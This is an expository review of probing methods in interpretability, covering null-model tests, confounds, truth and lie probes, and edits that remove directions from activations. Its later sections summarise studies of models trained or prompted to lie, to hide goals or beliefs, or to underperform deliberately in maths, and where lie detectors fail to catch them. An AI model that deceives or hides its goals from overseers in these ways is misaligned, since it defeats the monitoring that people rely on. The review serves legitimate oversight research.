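Many researchers prefer linear probes because a weak probe is less able to learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang found that a stronger probe, with a hidden layer, often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had labelled it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined two clues, the final "s" and the signs of a name, into a category that ELMo, the model being probed, may not itself represent.

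Pimentel and colleagues reply that the stronger probe made fewer errors overall and that we should always use the best probe available. Any probe's performance gives a lower bound on the information present, so a better probe gives a tighter bound. They also see no reason to penalise probes for memorising. Knowing a language involves remembering facts about words, and the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table.

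The two sides are largely measuring different things. Pimentel and colleagues are right to use the strongest probe to test whether information is present at all, although their own theorem makes the answer uninteresting in most cases. Measuring what training has made easy to extract requires a limit on the probe, and Pimentel and colleagues agree that future work should define ease of extraction more rigorously. Linearity is a reasonable limit because a network's next layer begins by multiplying the activation by matrices, but that layer then does more than a linear probe can. Even a linear probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline because, as Kunz and Kuhlmann point out, nobody has proved that a given small probe is too weak to learn a given task by itself.

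### One hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which collected cases of methods "explaining" random networks, also turns the problem into a statistical test. We run the whole analysis on the trained network and on B null models, such as copies with random weights, and compute

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The calculation adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because the trained network counts as one of the candidates. If training made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to come first, so the trained one would come first by luck one time in 21. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

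Testing many layers makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance, as in the salmon study. If we test twelve layers and apply the simplest correction, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by twelve, each layer needs a p-value of at most about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks as null models. We can use fewer random networks if we compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each one, because that is a single test.

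*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

**Sentiment.** Linear probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over the words of the review. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. The later layers began to outscore the random networks, but no layer's difference from them was statistically significant. The random networks probably did well because they still give each word its own vector, so the probe itself can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The experiment used only 1,000 reviews, so it may have missed a real advantage from training BERT, and it doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

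With 500 sentences, only probes on BERT's middle layers still identified parts of speech significantly more accurately than probes on the random networks. That advantage was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The other layers also carry information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

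One study found that linear probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and many people took this as a sign that the model had an internal map. A later experiment kept Pythia-160m's trained word vectors and randomised everything else. A probe on the word vectors alone reached an R² of about 0.45, and passing the vectors through the random layers lowered this to about 0.38. Probes did better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations.

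The result for places is the clearest success of the three. But random networks score so similarly on this task that even a modest improvement lies many standard deviations from their average, so the figure of 25 doesn't measure how much the layers added. Much of the geographic information was already in the word vectors, which fits older findings. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) notes that by 2009 researchers had recovered the relative locations of cities from patterns of word use.

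### Choosing a null model

The places experiment kept the trained word vectors because its question was what the later layers add. Randomising those too would have tested whether training mattered at all, including the training that put geography into the word vectors. Other comparisons address other questions:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Is there any relation between the activations and the labels? |
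| A random label for each word | How well can the probe memorise words? |
| Fixed word vectors | Is the property available without context? |
| Random weights throughout | Did training matter at all? |
| Random layers on trained word vectors | Did the trained layers add anything? |
| The same model earlier in training | When did the property become easy to decode? |

A result can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked what probes could decode from language models during training, including on tasks with pairs of numbers. With shuffled labels, the probes scored below 0.56, close to guessing, so the real labels clearly had some relation to the activations. But probes on the untrained models already scored between 0.86 and 0.89. The test pairs were new combinations of numbers from the probe's training data, so a probe could learn a value for each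 number and compare the values itself.

Sometimes a null model shows that the researcher has been probing for the wrong thing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules. Probes for a molecule's drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had changed something, but these probes couldn't detect it.

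In other cases, training makes a clear difference. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in the individual dimensions of three language models' activations. The features scored between 0.76 and 0.84 in the trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 in random copies. The random copies still scored above 0.5 because similar input vectors remain somewhat similar after passing through random layers.

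Even a probe that beats a suitable null model may be detecting a confound, or information that the model never uses.

### When a probe finds nothing

As with brain scans, a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. Conneau and colleagues tested a network that had learned to reproduce its input sentence from a single vector, so that vector had to contain a good deal of information about the words. Yet a probe correctly identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained only 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.8 per cent for the same network design with random weights. They suggest that the trained network stored the words in a form too complex for their probe, even though the probe wasn't restricted to being linear. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the current consensus is that a negative result from a linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly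 decodable where the researcher looked.

The researcher may also have probed for the wrong property. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known case in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Linear probes on a model trained to predict Othello moves could tell black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which seemed to suggest that the model encoded the board non-linearly. But when researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

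We can convert between the two labellings if we know whose turn it is. Let a be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move, and b be 1 if that player is black, with both 0 otherwise. The piece is white exactly when a and b differ. No linear probe can compute this from a and b. Its score w₁a + w₂b + c would have to be positive for the white cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and adding those two scores gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. It would also have to be negative for the black cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), which gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, a contradiction. So a model could represent both a and b linearly, and therefore hold all the information needed to tell black from white, but a linear probe for colour would still fail.

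## How can an accurate probe measure the wrong property?

If two properties have the same labels on every training example, nothing in the data tells a probe which one to learn. Suppose that all the true statements we collect are familiar, like "Paris is in France", and all the false ones are unfamiliar. Suppose also that a model's activations contain a number t, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a number f, which is +1 for familiar statements and −1 for unfamiliar ones. A linear probe computes the score

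s = w₁t + w₂f

On the training data, t and f are always equal, so s = (w₁ + w₂)t and only the sum of the weights matters. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) therefore give identical scores for every training statement. But for a true statement that few people have heard, t is 1 and f is −1, and the same weights give scores of 2, −2 and 0.

Testing the probe on new statements from the same collection does not show whether it measures familiarity instead of the intended property. We need statements for which the two properties disagree, and to collect those we first have to suspect that the probe is measuring familiarity.

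### Three types of reasoning from three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether the language model Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for deduction (applying rules to reach a necessary conclusion), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (looking for the best explanation). They took 250 questions of each type from existing benchmarks: logic puzzles from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, science questions from ARC-Challenge for induction and, for abduction, αNLI questions that ask which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. The model answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly. A linear probe on layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy on questions it had not been trained on.

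Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a probe that detected only the benchmark would have been just as accurate. Questions in αNLI, the abductive benchmark, also have two answer options, while those in the others have four. The number of options alone should give an accuracy of about two-thirds, because it identifies every abductive question and leaves only a guess between the other two types. Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3 per cent for this test, which looks like a mistake. The probe remained nearly perfect on the four-option questions alone, so it could also rely on other differences, such as vocabulary or subject matter.

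To remove the effect of format, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because each reasoning type had its own benchmark. The regression therefore removed the average difference between the types, whatever had caused it. Suppose one number in the activations measured deduction, and was 5 and 7 for two deductive questions but 1 and 3 for two inductive ones. The regression would predict the average for each benchmark, 6 and 2. Subtracting these averages leaves −1 and 1 for both types, so a linear probe can no longer separate them. Sahoo and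 colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal. They leave to future work a milder version that would adjust only for the number of options and the response length.

They also tried to change the model's reasoning by adding the average difference between two reasoning types to its activations. The model then correctly answered 40 per cent of a set of at most 15 questions that it had originally got wrong, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives p = 6/21, or 0.286. With 15 questions, a single answer changes the result by almost 7 percentage points, so this experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

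The study gives good reason to think that the probe's 100 per cent accuracy is not evidence about reasoning, but it does not show that the model handles deductive, inductive and abductive questions in the same way. Testing that would require questions of all three types with the same format and similar vocabulary, which Sahoo and colleagues also recommend.

### Allies and rivals

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied the same ambiguity in a game where the competing labels can be separated. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

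| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model replies with a letter. The prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

Suppose we train a truth probe only on ally trials, as a developer with only examples of honest behaviour might. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same on all of these trials. Training a probe for the prescribed answer would therefore use the same activations and labels, and produce the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

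Now we test the probe on rival trials. Its AUROC as a truth probe is the chance that a random trial with a secret bit of 1 scores above a random trial with a secret bit of 0. Call this a. The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the secret bit is 0. So the same probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is the chance that a trial with a secret bit of 0 scores above one with a secret bit of 1, which is 1 − a if ties count as half. Therefore

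AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

A probe that scores 0.1 for truth necessarily scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer. A probe that had learned the prescribed answer would produce this result, so the 0.1 alone doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals on every trial tested. Probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 at the final layer, across three separately trained copies of the model. Probes trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials, labelled with the true bit, scored 1.000 on the same test trials, so the truth was still decodable. Training on ally trials doesn't always produce a reversed probe. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals one fixed answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probes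 scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

When a probe is refitted for each prompt, a difference in scores between prompts can also come from the refitting rather than from a change in the model's representation. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals, and trained a probe on ally trials under one of them. For each of the other 14, he compared this frozen probe with a new one refitted to that wording's ally trials. On rival trials, the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, which on its own would suggest that some wordings inverted the model's representation of truth. Under one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival-trial activations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, so the difference came entirely from the probes.

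Freezing the probe is not always better than refitting it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities in the prompt. A probe fitted on the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only ones, so we can't tell how much of their advantage came from separating the labels. And because the original prompt states the bit, the probes may have been reading a stored copy of it. The version with two quantities gives some evidence against simple copying, because probes could not recover the bit until after layer 16, compared with layer 4 when the prompt stated it. But Jayabahu couldn't get any model to deceive rivals reliably in that version. The remedy also requires labelled lies, which a developer may not have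 if the model has never been caught lying.

### The search for a truth direction

Researchers had run into this ambiguity before, while looking for a direction in activation space that corresponds to truth. In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether with a method called contrast-consistent search. It takes pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

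(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80 per cent, although they trained the probe without labels showing which statements were true.

But any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair can reduce this loss to zero. For example, if most people believe exactly one statement in each pair, a probe that tracks popular belief would do as well as one that tracks truth. Farquhar and colleagues raised related ambiguities in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023).

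In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried contrast-consistent search on LLaMA 30B. The probes reached a low loss but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. They also trained ordinary probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals and cities. These probes generally did well on new subjects, but five of six did worse than chance on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that detected whether the earth is associated with orbiting the sun, rather than whether the statement is true, would make this mistake. Adding 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data did not fix the problem for negated scientific facts.

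Other properties might coincide with truth in a set of statements labeled true or false. A true statement may also be widely believed, easy to check online, or written in the style of Wikipedia. Better data can rule out some of these properties, but researchers can only label statements whose truth they know, and those are mostly statements that educated people agree on.

More recently, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truth probes on a wider range of statements in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, which rules out many narrow explanations of their accuracy. But they scored only about 0.55 on two other datasets. One contained sycophantic lies, where the model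 gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the instruction.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general truth directions, which the narrower probes missed, and directions that work only for particular kinds of statement. So when a probe trained on one kind of statement fails on another, that doesn't show that the two kinds of truth have nothing in common. But the joint probe may have succeeded by adding up several unrelated signals, each informative about one kind of statement, a possibility Ying and colleagues mention.

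A measure of similarity between probes explained almost all the variation in how well they transferred to new domains (R² = 0.98). It gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary, which amounts to taking the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. The angle between the probes' directions explained much less (R² = 0.56). But the first measure requires a probe already trained on the new domain, so we can't use it to predict whether a probe will fail on a kind of lie for which we have no examples.

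### From false statements to lies

A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so a lie probe has to do more than detect false statements. Researchers often obtain lies by instructing a model to be dishonest, and a probe trained on these examples may detect the instruction instead of the lie.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, though one could reasonably object that an actor isn't lying. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes they tested scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the true answers followed an assistant prompt and all the false ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could score well by recognising the prompt rather than the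 lie. When the researchers placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another from 0.862 to 0.438, while a third stayed at about 0.90.

They also tested the probes on pairs of answers in which the correct one broke an instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and several scored below 0.11, as we would expect if they were tracking compliance. The exception scored 0.956, but it had scored 0.196 in the original role-play test, so it wasn't a reliable truth probe either.

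Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts together with questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. It scored 1.000 on the obedience test, as expected, because they had chosen its training data to separate truth from compliance. Its score of 0.976 on the role-play test with a shared prompt is better evidence, because its training data contained no role-play characters. There are probably other confounds. On the model Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but 0.171 on the role-play test.

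The lies we most want to catch are those a model tells without being instructed to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for one on Llama 3.3 70B. But most of the deceptive responses were written by models that had been prompted to deceive. For the larger model, only 122 of 2,928 were spontaneous. Across both models and two sets of training data, the probes scored instructed deceptive responses higher than truthful responses to the same questions 90 to 100 per cent of the time. For spontaneous deception, they did so 53 to 72 per cent of the time.

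The spontaneous lies were also much subtler. In one case, the "deceptive" response disclosed a security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful one. So the low scores could partly reflect how little deception there was to detect.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found better transfer in Llama 3.1 70B. Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, and the best probes trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception. The scores may differ because spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, and a probe that can detect those can also detect more obvious ones. But the experiment covered only one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios.

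### Lies that the text does not reveal

Training can also give a model something to lie about. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a behaviour or belief. One version treats every user as female. When asked to translate a user's sentence into French, it chooses feminine word endings and cites the user's gender in its written reasoning, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

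Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested two activation probes and a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers. When prompts told the original models to lie, the three detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, they were between 0.50 and 0.65, and guessing would score 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. The researchers also found a calibration error in an influential earlier study of deception probes, which had reported detecting at least 96 per cent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Correcting the error reduced the detection rate to 73.2 per cent.

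Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) later got much better results on seven models from the same project and one of their own. They trained more flexible probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 varied sources. In many of these, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows both honest and dishonest answers, so the reply "Yes" is sometimes true and sometimes false. A reader could find every falsehood in the training data from the text alone. They tested whether the probes could also detect falsehoods that a reader could not, such as a model's denial of a goal it had acquired in training.

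One test compared each model's denials of its own hidden goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that hid its deliberate underperformance in maths. In a separate comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, and the denial was true for only one of them. The probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995, which the wording of the denials can't explain.

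This is the strongest evidence so far that a lie probe can detect more than the surface of a text. It is less clear that the probes found anything hidden, because asking the models directly worked about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. These AUROC scores cannot be compared directly with Cooney and colleagues' balanced accuracy scores, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold for calling something a lie and AUROC does not.

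The failure on the maths model could be due to either the probe or the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model doesn't believe it underperforms, in which case its denial is not a lie and the label is wrong. When they showed the model an example of the behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. They also checked their explanation with a separate method for interpreting activations. Without such checks, we could blame the labels for every failure, and no test could show that the probe was at fault.

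### The shortage of labelled lies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to testing deception detectors is a lack of examples that we can confidently label. They focus on strategic deception, which means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, in which case it isn't deceiving anyone in this sense. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, without any aim of misleading Alice.

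If we label a model's fiction as lies, we may train a probe to detect fiction instead of lying. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether some classified documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but with stage directions such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing a story.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and assume it still holds in another. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to convince the model otherwise. Gemini might therefore have been mistaken rather than lying when it claimed to be Qwen.

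One partial solution is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. This avoids the question of intent but still requires researchers to know what the model believes. Another is to label a response as deceptive if the model writes down a plan to deceive. But then researchers will label a lie as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, and every lie in the training data will come with talk of deception, which is a new confound. Cooney and colleagues also point out that verifying a model's beliefs is circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have another way of detecting the lie, so their test sets can't include lies that only a probe could find.

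## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

A probe can measure exactly the property we intended and still tell us little about how a model works, because the model may not use that property. Some unused information comes from the input. For example, the word vectors for "walks" and "walked" differ, and that difference can pass through many layers that don't use tense.

Other unused information is a by-product of computing something else. In the small difference network described earlier, the two hidden units are (1, 0) if only a is on and (0, 1) if only b is on. A probe can therefore detect which input is on, but the network adds the two units, so the output is 1 in both cases.

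### Networks that had no need of tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately created a case in which networks didn't need a piece of information in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the training data contained only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

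They then trained probes to tell past from present on a separate set of sentences, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate when the network had been trained on past-tense sentences and 82.9 per cent accurate when it had been trained on a mix. Results were similar for probes that tested whether the subject or object of a sentence was singular.

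Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the same network started with random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 per cent, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training. But networks can also retain irrelevant information without pretrained vectors. In one artificial task, a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. Half of the strings also had a c at a random place. Probes detected the c well above chance, though less accurately in networks with shorter activation vectors, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

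These experiments show that training did not require the information. To find out whether a particular model uses it anyway, we have to change its activations.

### Removing a direction

The most direct method is to remove the direction that the probe found. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, we replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the projection w·h is 3, so h′ = (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4). After this subtraction, every activation has a projection of zero on w, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. We run the rest of the model from h′ and see whether its output changes. If the next step computes 2x + y from an activation (x, y), its result drops from 10 to 4, but if it computes only y, the result stays at 4.

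In the difference network, the direction (1, −1)/√2 separates the two cases in which one input is on. Removing it turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (½, ½). No probe can now tell which input was on, but the output is still ½ + ½ = 1, so the network was not using that information.

In large models, a new probe can often find the same property along another direction after we remove the first. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed directions from BERT's activations in rounds. They trained a linear probe, removed all its directions, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until a probe did barely better than always choosing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction step.

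With a set of 12 part-of-speech tags, this procedure took 22 rounds and removed 264 directions from activations with 768 dimensions. Removing that many directions could harm a model regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also tried removing 264 random directions. If the random removal does as much harm, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.

BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94 per cent before any removal. The last three columns are in per cent:

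| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

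Removing the 12 tags lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. But removing phrase boundaries did not lower it, even though probes could identify them with accuracy well above the 59 per cent expected from guessing.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much removing that property affected the model's predictions. They tested only six properties, and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The contrast between part of speech and phrase boundaries is more informative because each has its own random control.

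In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy started at about 57 per cent. Removing the 12 tags cut it to 33 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for removing random directions, and BERT began to replace grammatical words with unsuitable ones, such as "and" with "rotate". Removing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.5 points, and random removal lowered it by less than half a point, so BERT seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries in this setting. Removing grammatical relations cut accuracy to 4.7 per cent, but so did removing random directions, because the procedure had deleted practically everything. That drop is therefore not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

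A property that the model doesn't use at the last layer may still have mattered earlier, and removing it from an early layer may not keep it out of later ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from any one of the first seven layers, with the word visible again, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. Their method removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers could have converted the remaining information back into a form that such a probe can read.

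### Removing all of it and nothing else

An edit of this kind should be complete, meaning that it changes or removes all of the model's information about the property. If some is left, the model may use it and behave as before. The edit should also be selective, meaning that it leaves other information alone. Otherwise, the output may change because the edit damaged something else. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, to compare a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.)

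To test whether their edits had also removed other information, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct label back and retrained its output step. With the 12 tags, accuracy recovered to 97 per cent, which suggests that losing the tags was enough to explain the drop. With grammatical relations, it recovered to only 74 per cent, so that edit had removed much more than the relations. A later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), found that the original removal method reduced accuracy less than removing random directions did in two of three cases. Two more precise methods always reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did, and restoring the label recovered more of the loss than it did with the original method.

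Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both requirements in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. Their test sentences resembled "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The edit targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and was supposed to leave the number of the nearer noun, "keys", unchanged. They checked the result with separate probes trained on different data.

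Suppose the checking probe gives "plural" a probability of p after the edit. If the edit was supposed to turn singular into plural, its completeness is p. If it was supposed to erase number altogether, the ideal is p = 0.5, and completeness is

C = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

An erasure that leaves p at 0.8 therefore scores 0.4. Selectivity S measures how little the probabilities for the other noun changed, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers combine the two as 2CS/(C + S), so an edit that does nothing scores low despite its perfect selectivity.

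These requirements conflict when two properties share directions. Say the subject's number shifts the activation along (1, 0) and the nearer noun's number shifts it along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out (1, 0) removes the first shift but also shortens the second to (0, 0.8). In BERT's last layer, stronger edits were generally more complete, but beyond a certain strength they damaged information about the other noun. These are the scores at each method's best setting:

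| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Replacement, using the same kind of linear probe | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Replacement, using a non-linear probe (best of three) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Replacing "singular" with "plural" worked much better than erasing number. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The checking probe was therefore never trained on such an activation and may give a confident but meaningless answer. If so, the low completeness of removal is partly due to how it was measured. The best form of replacement also varied by layer, and non-linear edits had the highest combined scores in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers.

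A deeper limitation of the checks is that they use probes to judge edits made with probes. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* that the boundary a probe draws between singular and plural may not be the one the model uses. They edit without a probe, by moving the activation in the direction that most increases the model's score for "are" relative to "is". Their edits got better combined scores than earlier methods on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. But an edit designed to produce "are" can succeed even if the model normally chooses its verbs in some other way.

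### Moving Paris to Germany

Replacement also allows a stricter test of use, because we can predict which new answer the model should give. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as "Paris is in France" in four Llama and Qwen models, covering five subject areas, including places, people and organisms. A linear method recovered the right category from the activations of all four models, with accuracies between 53 and 98 per cent depending on the model and subject.

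The researchers then subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" and added the one for "part of Germany". They counted an edit as successful if the model then assigned a higher probability to Germany than to France. Success rates ranged from 12 to 75 per cent. For organisms, decoding accuracy was 90 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B and 80 per cent in Qwen3 14B, but the edits worked 65 per cent of the time in Llama and 12 per cent in Qwen.

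Qwen3 14B may still use its information about organisms. The method may have found a direction that was good for decoding but poor for editing, or the model may have stored a second copy of the information elsewhere. The choice of method matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, directions from an ordinary linear classifier succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for directions from the researchers' own method.

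Random changes of the same size succeeded only 0.14 per cent of the time on that model, so the 56 per cent was not the result of general disturbance. However, a random change is unlikely to make the model favour one particular wrong country, and it can succeed much more often when the outcome is less specific. In Luikham's experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, pushing activations away from a deception direction turned 86 or 97 per cent of fabricated answers into honest ones, depending on which data the direction came from. Random directions did so 35 per cent of the time. The deception directions clearly had an effect beyond that of random ones, but without the control we would have overestimated it.

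### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe's direction matter to the model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma 2 9B to give false answers about factual statements, and used an existing truth probe on its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation down into features φ₁, φ₂, … with strengths α₁, α₂, … . Whether such features are meaningful units is a separate question. The probe's score is then roughly

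w·h ≈ α₁(w·φ₁) + α₂(w·φ₂) + …

They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of w·φᵢ, which is how heavily the probe weights a feature, and separately by how much a tiny change in αᵢ would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

Next, they subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27 per cent. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed the answer for 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it for 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

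The random features are a weak control because most features are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Probe-only features are a more useful comparison, but the gap between them and shared features narrowed when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent.

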